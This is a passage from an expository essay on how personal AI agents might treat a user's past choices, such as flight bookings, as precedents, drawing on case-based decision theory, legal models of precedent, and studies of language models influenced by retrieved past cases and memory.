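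The confidence formula also measures only how close the past cases are and how well they agree. If Mara had booked ten work trips under her employer's cap, all ten would be one-stop flights. An agent using the formula could then book a one-stop flight for her holiday with high confidence, especially if trip purpose wasn't one of its features.

Around the same time, Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University were developing the Calendar Apprentice, which predicted a meeting's location, length and day of the week. It used two competing methods, a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of questions, and a neural network. Kozierok and Maes preferred to keep the individual cases, because turning them into general rules loses detail. This required more computation for each suggestion, and they proposed that their agent update its weights overnight.

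### Selecting cases by their usefulness

The MIT agent learned which features predict what the user does, while one version of Memento learns to predict which past cases will lead to a good result. Each case consists of a task, the plan the system followed, and a 1 or 0 for success or failure. Memento's basic version retrieves the cases whose tasks have the highest cosine similarity to the new one. The learned version trains a small neural network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *c*), the probability that case *c* will be a good reference for the new task *s*, and retrieves the cases with the highest estimates.

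After each task, the system compares the estimate with the result *r*, using a standard measure of error:

loss = −*r* log *Q* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *Q*)

If the network gives a case a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the task succeeds and about 2.30 when it fails. After a failure, training lowers the estimate for similar combinations of task and case. A case that has tended to lead to failure can therefore drop in the ranking even if its wording is very similar to the new task's.

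The measured advantage is small. After five rounds on a set of factual questions, the learned version scored 85.44 percent, the similarity version 84.85 and a version without past cases 84.47.

This method also requires a record of whether each task succeeded, which a flight confirmation doesn't provide. Mara's agent could count a proposal as successful whenever she approved it. It would then learn which precedents lead to proposals she approves, including any that she approves at 1 a.m. because they are cheap. It would also have only four bookings to learn from, while Memento had about 3,000 training examples.

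Memento stores failures as well as successes, since failures can show what to avoid. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, worries that the effort of searching a library that keeps every case can outweigh the benefit, and adds a five-part quality filter. The filter can use the validation scores of data-science models, but a personal agent booking a holiday has no such scores.

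### Copying choices or learning from results

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a model in which people judge each option by how well it turned out in similar situations. They were describing how people decide under uncertainty, but an agent could use the same rule. The score of an act *a* is

*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) *u*(*r*), summed over the past cases in which the person chose *a*

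The similarity *s*(*p*, *q*) is the same as in the vote. The new term, *u*(*r*), is the value of the result *r*. Suppose the results of Mara's bookings were worth 0 for A, +1 for B, −1 for C and +1 for D.

| Booking | Mara bought | Similarity | Contribution to the vote | Value of the result | Contribution to *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One-stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Nonstop | 0.7 | 0.7 | +1 | 0.7 |
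| C | One-stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| D | Nonstop | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1 | 0.6 |
| Total for one-stop | | | 1.7 | | −0.8 |
| Total for nonstop | | | 1.3 | | 1.3 |

An agent that copies Mara's choices buys the one-stop, while an agent that learns from her results buys the nonstop, even though both use the same four bookings and similarities. The first agent's vote counts booking C in favour of the one-stop because Mara bought it, but the second agent counts it against the one-stop because she missed her connection.

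Most of these values are guesses, since the log contains no verdict on A, B or D. But the recommendation doesn't depend on them. If the agent used −1 for C and 0 for everything else, the nonstop would still score higher, at 0 against −0.8.

It does depend on whether C's bad result helps predict how the next trip will go. If the chance of missing that connection was only 5 percent, Mara was unlucky, and the agent would be turning down a reasonable flight because of one bad result. If she had taken twenty similar flights and the other nineteen had gone well, the agent could see that the missed connection was unusual.

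The outcome also depends on where zero falls on the value scale. Suppose Mara rated the same bookings 9, 10, 8 and 10 out of ten, and the agent used these ratings as values. The one-stop would score 0.9 × 9 + 0.8 × 8 = 14.5 and the nonstop 0.7 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 13, so the one-stop would win despite its lower ratings. When every result has a large positive value, every past choice adds to its option's total, so the formula behaves much like the vote.

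When past results are rated, zero has to mark a result that is just good enough, which economists call an *aspiration level*. An option that Mara has never tried scores zero, because there are no cases to add up. The agent then recommends a familiar option if it has been satisfactory, and something new if every familiar option has been disappointing. With ratings out of ten, it would never recommend anything new, since even a terrible hotel gets at least one point.

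Treating all untried options as equal ignores what people know about options that resemble ones they have tried. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) extends the theory so that experience with one act can count towards similar acts. Mara's good experience with nonstop flights could then count in favour of a direct train she has never taken.

The agent also needs a way to determine its similarities and values. Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) proved that both can in principle be derived from a person's preferences, if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions. But this requires knowing how the person would rank the options in many different contexts, which the agent can't learn from the four purchases in Mara's log.

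## What a past decision conveys without its reasons

When Mara's agent retrieves booking B, it finds that she once paid $80 extra for a nonstop on a four-day trip. She may have paid because the trip was short, or because the one-stop landed after midnight. The new trip is just as short, but its one-stop lands at four in the afternoon. Whether B supports paying extra again therefore depends on her reason, which her log doesn't contain.

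Courts face this problem whenever a new dispute only partly resembles an old one. Legal theorists have developed precise accounts of what carries over from the old case. An agent can use these accounts without treating past decisions as binding.

### Factors and results

Many of these accounts describe a case by its *factors*, the facts that favour one side or the other. CATO, a 1990s program that taught law students to argue from past cases, used factors to describe trade secret disputes. It had thirteen for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). For example, if the company that sued had taken security measures, that counted in its favour. A student could compare the factors in two cases to see which differences helped their client.

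In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, Mullins (2026) imagines a passenger who sues an airline for discrimination after it refuses to carry their pet crocodile. The crocodile is in a cage, which favours the passenger, but it is a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline. The court rules for the airline. A court later has to decide a case about a dog that also poses a risk and is on a leash, but is the passenger's assistance animal. Mullins treats the leash and the cage as the same factor.

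The philosopher John Horty introduced two models of how far such a ruling reaches. Under the *result model*, an old case governs a new one only if the new one is at least as strong for the side that won. Let *W* be the factors for the winning side in the old case and *L* the factors for the losing side, and let *W*′ and *L*′ be the factors for the same two sides in the new case. The old case governs when

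*W* ⊆ *W*′ and *L*′ ⊆ *L*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left set is also in the right set. For the old ruling to govern, the new case must keep every factor that favoured the winner and add none for the loser. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes this as *a fortiori* reasoning, in which every difference leaves the argument for the old outcome at least as strong. The dog's owner has an extra factor because the dog, unlike the crocodile, is an assistance animal. The crocodile ruling therefore doesn't govern, and the court can decide either way.

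### Adding the reason

Horty's *reason model* also uses the reason the court gave. If the court ruled for the airline because the crocodile was a risk, the ruling ranks that risk above the cage, and later courts may not reverse the ranking. The court in the dog's case can't rule for the passenger merely because the dog is on a leash, but it can do so because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor absent from the crocodile's case.

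Suppose the court gives that reason, and another passenger then brings an assistance dog that isn't on a leash. Under the reason model, this passenger must win too, because in the leashed dog's case the court ranked being an assistance animal above the risk. Under the result model, the court can decide either way, because the leash, which favoured the passenger in the earlier case, is missing.

Booking B has the same structure. The short trip and the one-stop's arrival after midnight favoured the nonstop, while the lower fare favoured the one-stop. The new trip is also short and its one-stop is also cheaper, but that flight doesn't arrive late.

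| What the agent knows about B | What outweighed the saving | Effect on the new trip |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's reason was the short trip | The short trip | Supports the nonstop |
| Her reason was the late arrival | Avoiding the late arrival | None |
| Her reason was both together | The two combined | None |
| Only that she bought the nonstop | The two combined, at least | Does not govern |

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special kind of reason model, in which the reason includes every factor on the winning side. This is why the last two rows match. An agent that knows only which flight Mara bought can't safely assume a narrower reason. Most of the records in her library likewise show what she chose but not why.

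These models also treat a saving as either present or absent. Mara gave up an $80 saving in booking B, and the nonstop would now cost her $130 extra. If a trip being short was enough reason for her to spend the extra $80, it may not be enough reason to spend $130. An agent that took the amounts into account could apply B to short trips where the nonstop costs up to $80 more, but the new trip would fall outside that range whatever her reason was. Mullins leaves amounts out to keep the presentation simple, and notes that other versions of the reason model include them. An agent that books flights would need one of those versions.

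### Choosing the factors

"Short trip" and "late arrival" are already interpretations of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates the difficulty with a real case. A woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable. The ruling could apply to drinks, to anything people consume, or to any product that can cause injury if made carelessly. Lawyers choose between these readings by looking at the court's reasoning. According to the entry, without that reasoning there is no coherent way to settle which facts mattered.

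Mara's late arrival is ambiguous in the same way. She may have minded landing after midnight, missing the last train into town, or losing the first evening of her holiday. Whether B applied to a one-stop flight landing at 10 p.m. would depend on which of these the agent had written down. Even under the result model, which ignores stated reasons, someone has to decide what counts as a factor.

A language model can at least find likely factors in ordinary prose. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as insufficient income or a long employment history. A language model picked out the factors each past application shared with the new one, and a fixed logical procedure then worked out the decision. This did better than putting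 every case into a single prompt only when the new application had many factors. The researchers conclude that language models can reason about a few factors on their own but struggle as the number grows. A choice between two flights usually involves only a few, so the harder problem for Mara's agent is knowing which ones she cared about.

### Distinguishing and overruling

*Distinguishing* a precedent means setting it aside because a relevant fact differs in the new case. *Overruling* it means rejecting the earlier decision as wrong, so it no longer guides anyone. Suppose Mara did buy the nonstop in booking B because the trip was short. On the new trip, the one-stop has a layover in a city where a friend could meet her for lunch. That factor is new, so the agent can pick the one-stop and still accept that B was right. If Mara tells the agent that B was a waste of money, she has overruled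 it.

Distinguishing the old decision adds to the library, whereas overruling it removes what it had contributed. After distinguishing, the agent has one decision in which a short trip outweighed a saving, and another in which lunch with a friend and a saving together outweighed a short trip.

The agent can't distinguish B just by pointing out that the new one-stop lands in the afternoon. If the short trip was Mara's whole reason, the late arrival played no part in it, and requiring a late arrival now would change that reason. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. Courts do it, and Horty regards it as overruling in disguise. Mullins sees it as a limited kind of overruling, because the court must still respect the old case's facts and outcome. If courts could do it without limit, they could narrow every precedent to its own facts, and the reason model would be no different from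 the result model.

An agent that fills in missing reasons has nearly the same freedom. It can cite B, a real booking, to support whichever flight it already favours. It can decide that B was about the late arrival to justify the one-stop, or about the short trip to justify the nonstop.

One way around this is to treat an afternoon landing as a new factor in favour of the one-stop, but Mullins warns that the absence of a factor for one side doesn't always help the other. In a trade secrets case, the company suing has a stronger case if the defendant bribed one of its employees, but a defendant gets no credit for not having bribed anyone. Landing at four is arguably similar, since it removes an objection to the one-stop without giving Mara a reason to want it.

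The agent can also mistake a lack of information about a factor for the absence of that factor. Mara's price alert for B listed fares but not arrival times. If the agent assumes that a flight with no recorded arrival time landed at a normal hour, it will conclude that the short trip was the only factor in favour of the nonstop.

Booking C shows why an agent also needs a way to overrule past decisions. Suppose C was another four-day trip with no late arrival, and Mara gave up the nonstop to save $60. The new trip has the same factors, so under the result model C governs and the agent has to buy the one-stop, unless the new trip has a further factor favouring the nonstop. The new trip's larger saving strengthens the argument, because someone who accepts a stop to save $60 should accept one to save $130.

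C would also contradict B if Mara's reason in B was the short trip, because a short trip would then have outweighed $80 in B but been outweighed by a saving of $60 in C. The reason model starts from a set of cases without such contradictions, and few shoppers' records would provide one. The precedent that best fits the new trip is also a ticket that Mara bought at 1 a.m. and later complained about.

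### Evidence or authority

In common law countries, such as England and the United States, precedents have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *practical authority*. Later courts must follow them even if the earlier court got the law wrong, unless a court with the power to overrule them does so. A court without that power would therefore have to follow C even if C was a mistake. A decision has only *theoretical authority* if the circumstances in which someone made it, such as the time and evidence available, give good reason to think it was correct.

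People don't normally give their own past choices practical authority. According to the encyclopedia, they use them as a shortcut to the right answer and reconsider if they doubt the earlier choice. *Do precedents create rules?* argues that courts must treat the earlier decision as correct when they decide later cases. An agent has no grounds for assuming that a booking made at 1 a.m. was correct.

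The usual arguments for binding courts to precedent are also much weaker for one person. One argument is that people in the same position should get the same ruling, but Mara wrongs nobody by taking a nonstop in May and a one-stop in June. Another is that people need to know in advance what courts will do, but few people plan around how Mara flies. An earlier choice can still matter if someone has relied on it. If her mother agreed to visit again because she expected another nonstop, booking D gives Mara some reason to buy one.

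For an agent, the difference matters mainly for bad decisions. If precedents are evidence, the agent can give little weight to C, and none to A as a guide to Mara's taste. If precedents have authority, each one counts until Mara overrules it, which she can't do unless she knows it is in the library. Her endorsement comes closer to authority, but she can withdraw it at any time.

### Personal rules

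People do bind themselves by their own precedents in one sense. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people control their impulses partly by treating each choice as a test case for similar choices to come. Someone who skips the gym today has reason to expect that they will skip it next time too, so they stand to lose more than one visit.

The earlier gym example shows how this can change a decision. In advance, each visit was worth +1 to the man, but on the day it was worth −1. If he thinks only about today, he stays at home. If he believes that today's choice determines whether he also goes the next two times, going is worth −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, so he goes. Ainslie uses a different formula for how people discount the future, but grouping the visits has the same effect.

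The method works only while the person believes in the rule, so exceptions are risky. A birthday is a fairly safe excuse for cake because it comes once a year, but "I've had a hard day" could apply to most days. Lawyers call this kind of exception distinguishing a precedent, and here the person has an incentive to do it badly. Ainslie also connects personal rules with compulsive behaviour, in which people worry so much about setting a bad precedent that they can't make a sensible exception.

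A log doesn't show which choices follow such a rule. Suppose a woman never orders wine on weekdays because she is trying to drink less. Her receipts would look much the same if she disliked wine, so an agent might leave it off the order for her birthday dinner. If she breaks the rule one Tuesday, an agent that treats the order as an ordinary precedent might suggest wine the following Tuesday, even though she didn't want the exception to become a precedent. A language model that is good at finding differences between cases could also give her a convincing reason to break the rule every weeknight.

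### Following precedent to save effort

People also repeat old choices because deciding again takes work. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, study strategies that people and institutions adopt in advance to avoid thinking through every choice, such as fixed rules, presumptions that special circumstances can defeat, small reversible steps, and delegation. They describe following precedent as a kind of routine. In their view, judges usually follow an earlier decision without asking whether it was correct, because doing so saves effort and helps people plan without causing more mistakes overall.

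This justification holds even when a past choice reveals no preference. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that busy shoppers often just *pick* a toothpaste or a cereal, meaning that they take one without a reason to prefer it. A receipt for that toothpaste is poor evidence of the shopper's taste, but it is still a good precedent because the shopper was content with the result and would rather not think about the choice.

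Whether the agent should repeat a past decision or ask depends on the total cost of making decisions and of making mistakes. Suppose a question from the agent takes a minute of Mara's attention, which she values at $1. If repeating her last toothpaste order would be wrong one time in ten, and each mistake would cost her $2, the expected cost is 20 cents, so the agent should reorder. If following booking B would be wrong three times in ten, and each mistake would cost her $50, the expected cost is $15, so the agent should ask.

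Part of this argument is weaker for software than for people. An agent can compare two flights again in seconds, so copying an old answer saves it little effort. Copying can save Mara time, but she would lose some of that time if she had to correct the booking.

A presumption probably suits a personal agent better than a fixed rule. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit define a presumption as an instruction to act on an assumption unless and until certain circumstances arise, which lets someone proceed without first checking for all of them. "Reorder the usual coffee unless Mara says otherwise" lets the agent act while leaving Mara free to change her mind.

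Mara shouldn't need a good argument to use that freedom. A court that departs from a precedent has to distinguish it or overrule it, and explain why. But if she asks for tea, the agent shouldn't ask how today differs from the last forty times, when she ordered coffee. This creates a problem for the man at the gym, because he might send the same message, "cancel today's session", whether he has changed his mind or is giving in to temptation. If he has told the agent about his rule, it can remind him once, and then it should cancel the session.

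### Guessing the missing reason

A language model can suggest reasons that the log leaves out. Its training data includes many explanations of why people pay for nonstop flights, and it can combine the fares, the calendar and the time of booking into a plausible account of Mara's choice. Later courts also have to reconstruct reasons, because, as Mullins notes, courts seldom state them in a form that later judges can simply apply. But Mara's agent has only a confirmation email to work from, which is far less evidence than the long written judgment a later court starts with.

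Plausibility is a weak test, because models can produce good reasons for opposite conclusions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked a model whether a guest deserved a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The policy and request stayed the same, but the past cases shown with them changed. With one set of cases, the model approved the refund and described the hot water as an advertised amenity "that does not function". With another, it refused and called the same problem "a minor inconvenience". The model was explaining its own decisions rather than guessing the reasons for a person's, but a guest who saw only one of the explanations would have found it reasonable.

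A better test of a guessed reason is whether it predicts choices in cases where the rival reasons lead to different ones. For booking B, such a case is a short trip on which the one-stop lands at a convenient time. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that the short trip and the late arrival are equally likely to have been Mara's reason. It then finds a four-day trip on which the one-stop landed in the afternoon and the nonstop cost $80 more. The agent expects her to have bought the nonstop with a probability of 90 percent if her reason in B was the short trip, and 30 percent if it was the late arrival. If she bought the nonstop, the probability that her reason was the short trip rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. If she bought the one-stop, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or about 13 percent.

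If C was a four-day trip with no late arrival, it is close to this test, and it is evidence against the short trip as the reason. But Mara chose that flight at 1 a.m., so it isn't a clean test. More bookings like B wouldn't help, because they would also combine a short trip with a late arrival.

Researchers could also check guessed reasons against the reasons people gave when they chose, such as the OPeRA shoppers' explanations. They could hide these explanations, ask a model to guess each one from the page and the purchase, and compare its accuracy with that of a crude rule such as always answering "it was cheaper". A high score would show that the model is good at guessing shoppers' reasons in general, though it could still be wrong about Mara and booking B.

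Until the agent has evidence of this kind, it should label its guess as a guess and store the competing guesses with it. If it later treats the guess as a fact, it will apply B to every short trip Mara takes.

The agent can also ask her, "Would you have paid the $80 if the other flight had landed at four in the afternoon?" Her answer would separate the two reasons, although she may not remember. This wording doesn't suggest an answer, whereas "Did you pay extra because the trip was short?" invites her to agree. If the agent is going to ask her something anyway, it could just ask which of the two new flights she wants, but her answer about B would also help with the trip after this one.

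## How language models use the decisions they retrieve

Language models have no built-in equivalent of the rules courts use to decide which new cases a precedent applies to. Once Mara's agent has found her old bookings, it usually adds them to the model's input with the new choice and prompts it to decide. Each record has facts, such as the two fares, and a label, such as "bought the one-stop". The model may follow the label, compare the facts or ignore the record, and you can't tell which from a single answer.

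### Swapping labels and facts

In November 2026 Yao and colleagues measured the influence of labels and facts separately. The hot-water dispute described earlier, in which a model gave opposite reasons for the same refund request, comes from their experiment. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests with help from an AI assistant. They kept the 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model, approved in 25 to 75 percent of trials when it saw no past cases. These requests were close calls, so even a modest influence could change the outcome.

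The past cases were near-copies of each request with a few details changed. Under the policy, the facts called for approval in three copies and denial in three others. In the original hot-water dispute, the water ran out after ten minutes. In one copy that called for denial, the guests had left the tap running for an hour. In one that called for approval, there was no hot water at all during a winter stay. The model saw three copies at a time, either all marked approved, all marked denied, or all shown without a decision.

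| Facts of the past cases | Approval rate when marked as denied | Approval rate with no decision shown | Approval rate when marked as approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for approval | 6.4% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| Call for denial | 32.1% | 58.5% | 76.7% |

Changing the past cases' labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approvals by 33.6 points in the first row and 44.6 in the second, an average of 39.1. The request, the policy and the facts of those cases stayed the same.

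Following the labels on past cases helps when the labels are right. Three annotators judged a sample of the requests using only the policy. DeepSeek agreed with them 20.5 percentage points more often when it saw past cases whose labels matched their answer than when it saw no past cases, and 18.6 points less often when the labels contradicted their answer.

Warning the model reduced the label effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning, 21.8 when the instructions said that past decisions might be wrong and the written criteria decide, and 29.1 when they said not to rely on recorded decisions at all. Letting the model reason before answering also reduced the effect, from 55.1 to 37.5 points on a set of invented policies. Instructing an agent to "ignore purchases Mara may regret" could therefore leave much of their influence in place.

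### Differences between models

Yao and colleagues repeated the swaps with three Claude and three GPT models. They also used a second set of near-copies, which changed only the details covered by the rule in dispute. In this table, the label effect is the change in approvals when the label "approve" replaces "deny". The facts effect is the change in approvals when cases that deserve approval replace cases that deserve denial, with no labels on either. An asterisk marks results that could easily be chance.

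| Model | Label effect, original copies | Label effect, same-rule copies | Facts effect, original copies | Facts effect, same-rule copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
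| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8* | +2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the mid-sized GPT-6.1 Terra showed no positive label effect on average, but labels could still change individual cases. With the same-rule copies, "approve" labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20 others.

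The facts influenced all six Claude and GPT models. Surprisingly, past cases that deserved approval made the models less likely to approve the new request. Yao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. In *discriminative inference*, the model compares the request with strong cases and identifies what the request lacks, whether or not that is decisive under the policy. In a *contrast bias*, strong cases raise the model's standard for approval, so having ten minutes of hot water looks tolerable next to having none. For DeepSeek, the effect was about the same size on requests the annotators would approve as on those they would deny, which doesn't show which explanation is correct.

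Past decisions can therefore do harm even when their outcomes are hidden. Sol agreed with the annotators in 94.9 percent of decisions when it saw no past cases, and less often when it saw any of the sets of unlabelled cases. If past flight prices have a similar effect, booking A's $150 premium could make the new $130 premium look reasonable, and booking C's $60 premium could make it look high, even if the agent never told the model what Mara bought.

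### Near-copies and searched stores

The label effect depended heavily on how closely the past cases resembled the request. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, and the remaining effect could be chance. The facts effect shrank less, from −30.3 points to −16.7. In a personal log, nearly identical purchases, such as a weekly grocery order or a regular train journey, may therefore have the strongest influence. Mara's four flights differ more from one another.

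They also tested a design closer to a precedent library, in which a keyword search picked the top three matches for each request from a store of 780 labelled near-copies. When they reversed every label in the store, DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points towards the wrong labels. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store contained no copies of the request itself. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

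But correct precedents didn't help those two models either. When the search returned accurately labelled cases, agreement with the annotators was 19.7 points lower for Opus and 15.4 points lower for Sol than when they saw no past cases. A strong model that already has a written policy may gain little from precedents and can lose accuracy by reading them. Mara has no written policy on layovers, so her agent can't avoid the problem by leaving out her past decisions.

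The size of these effects may not carry over to ordinary requests, because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and chose requests on which DeepSeek wavered. They note that nobody has yet repeated the test with records of real requests.

A model's own recent answers can also influence it, even without a search. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals. Each item came either first in a conversation or after 5 to 50 questions with mostly the same answer. The earlier answers shifted the models' judgments by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items where a model was already unsure. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty. An agent that has just declined ten invitations in one conversation might therefore be slightly more likely to decline the next. Temkit's simplest remedy is to start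 a new conversation for each item.

### Past purchases and willingness to pay

An agent can follow a policy when it decides on refunds, but to choose between flights it has to decide how much comfort is worth. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three large models 240 choices of this second kind, each between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They told the models that the user relied on the assistant to make all their decisions.

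From the answers, they estimated the model's *willingness to pay*, the extra price at which it would be indifferent between having a feature and not having it. They used a standard model of choice, which gives each option a score *U* and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(*U*_A) / (exp(*U*_A) + exp(*U*_B))

Suppose that for Mara's agent, avoiding a stop adds 1.2 to a flight's score and each dollar subtracts 0.01. The agent's willingness to pay for a nonstop is 1.2/0.01, or $120. At a premium of $130, the nonstop scores 0.1 less than the one-stop, so the agent picks the nonstop about 48 percent of the time. If examples of expensive purchases raised the value of avoiding a stop to 1.5, the agent's willingness to pay would rise to $150, and it would pick the nonstop about 55 percent of the time at the same premium.

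Reusens and colleagues found that, without any information about the user, the models they tested generally valued hotel features more highly than human guests had in an earlier study. Adding past choices of the more expensive room raised the models' willingness to pay, and adding choices of the cheaper room lowered it. The researchers used either one or three past choices, which they had generated at random or constructed for the test, so the choices didn't reflect any real person's taste.

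The models' willingness to pay also rose when the user was described as a business traveller whose company was covering everything, and fell when the user was described as a student on a tight budget. In the tests that combined descriptions with past choices, the two always agreed, with the business traveller always having picked the expensive room and the student the cheap one. Booking A has the opposite pattern, a cheap flight on a work trip, and a model would have to recognise that the trip's spending cap explains the choice.

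### How agents copy old mistakes

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when an agent keeps adding its own decisions to the records it learns from. The study's three agents answered questions about health records, planned short routes for a self-driving car, and identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each agent retrieved one to four similar past tasks and used its earlier outputs as examples.

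Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely an agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. They call this *experience following*. It is useful if the stored output is good, but if the agent copies a mistake, the copy can be saved to memory as another example.

The study compared four policies for adding records. One kept a fixed set of examples, and another added everything the agent did. The other two added only outputs that passed a check. In one, a language model judged the output. In the other, a strict comparison with the correct answer stood in for a human reviewer.

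| Policy | Health records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Network attacks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Language model selects | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict selection | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Strict selection worked best for every agent. Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for the health-records and driving agents, and made almost no difference for the network agent.

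To test whether stored errors were responsible, the researchers replaced the driving agent's retrieved outputs with the correct routes. Performance improved immediately. The gap between the original and corrected versions widened over time when the agent added every record to its memory or relied on a language model to select records. This is good evidence of *error propagation*, in which one mistake leads to others through the agent's memory.

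Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. The driving agent showed similar trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but those are also older than the models in Yao's experiment. The largest of those newer models showed no general tendency to follow labels, so they might copy fewer mistakes.

Mara's agent could create the same kind of loop without copying anything that looks like an error. In the earlier similarity-weighted vote, her past bookings favoured the one-stop by 1.7 to 1.3. Suppose the agent buys that flight, adds it to the library as Mara's choice, and gives it a similarity of 0.9 to the next trip. If the other similarities stay the same, the vote becomes 2.6 to 1.3, and after another such purchase it becomes 3.5 to 1.3, though Mara has made no new choice. Strict selection couldn't prevent this, because there are no correct answers to check her flight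 bookings against.

### Rules that outlive their source

Agents also draw general rules from their records, and these rules can spread mistakes less visibly. An agent might look at bookings A and C and write "Mara prefers the cheapest flight". It then buys cheap flights, and those purchases become evidence for the rule. If Mara deletes the rule, the purchases remain, and the agent may derive the rule from them again.

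Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They tested three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks, over ten rounds in which the agents could learn from their own attempts. On average, agents that kept raw records of those attempts succeeded on 53.5 percent of new tasks, compared with 49.0 percent for agents that kept only the rules they had drawn from the records and 49.3 percent for agents that kept both.

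The researchers' own method did best, at 59.9 percent. It keeps the raw records, writes temporary guidance for the current task when that seems useful, and then discards it. In a direct comparison, discarding the guidance beat storing it by 3.3 to 28 points in all four combinations of model and task. The method doesn't fully break the loop, because bad guidance can still affect a stored attempt. But the results support keeping Mara's individual bookings, even if the agent also shows her a short summary.

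An accurate memory can also mislead an agent. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent solved in three out of three runs without memory but failed with it. A language model compared the runs and traced 52 percent of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20 percent of the failures, the item was wrong. In the rest of the 52 percent, the agent applied a valid item where it didn't belong, misused it, or followed it when a better one was available. Booking A, an accurate record of a work trip, could cause such a failure if the agent applied it to a holiday.

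### Case law grounding

The most encouraging results for precedents come from *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025). Chen and Zhang wanted people and language models to make decisions that matched a particular group's standards, which written rules often describe badly. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was to rate how toxic a social media post was, from 1 to 5, by the standards of either of two groups with different experiences of online abuse.

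Their method has three steps:

1. *Retrieve*: embeddings find the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. *Select*: a person or language model marks each past case as relevant or not.
3. *Decide*: the method adopts the most common decision among the relevant cases. If there is a tie, the past case closest to the new one settles it.

Chen and Zhang compared this method with giving people or models the written guidelines. With GPT-4 Turbo, the method was more accurate in four of the five groups, by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points. When people selected the cases, it was more accurate in the same four groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 points. In the fifth group, a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that the community's lenient moderation may be the reason.

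The precedents were *binding*, meaning the final decision had to come from the selected cases. To test how much this mattered, the researchers also asked people, but not language models, for their own decision after reading the cases. In the four groups where the method had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on guidelines. In the dispute community, however, free decisions beat guideline-based ones by 20 points.

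Binding precedents probably helped partly by limiting the influence of the decider's own taste. That could help Mara too, because the models in the hotel experiment tended to value comfort more than human guests did. But her precedents would be much weaker than the ones in this study. Moderators made their decisions to enforce a community's standards, and the toxicity scores were averages of ratings that people gave on request, so both were deliberate judgments about the question at hand. One of Mara's flight purchases may instead reflect a spending cap or a hurried choice at 1 a.m., and her odd choices can't be averaged out across many people as the toxicity ratings were.

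The method could go wrong with her bookings even if the model selects sensibly. Suppose it rejects A because it was a work trip and D because it was her mother's ticket. That leaves B, a nonstop, and C, a one-stop. C wins the tie because its similarity in the earlier vote was 0.8, compared with 0.7 for B. The agent would then buy the one-stop because of a booking that ended in a missed connection.

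The study also measured accuracy against the same kind of decisions it used as precedents. For the Reddit comments, the right answer was whatever the moderators had done, so if the method repeated a mistake they made consistently, that would count as correct.

### Statements and habits

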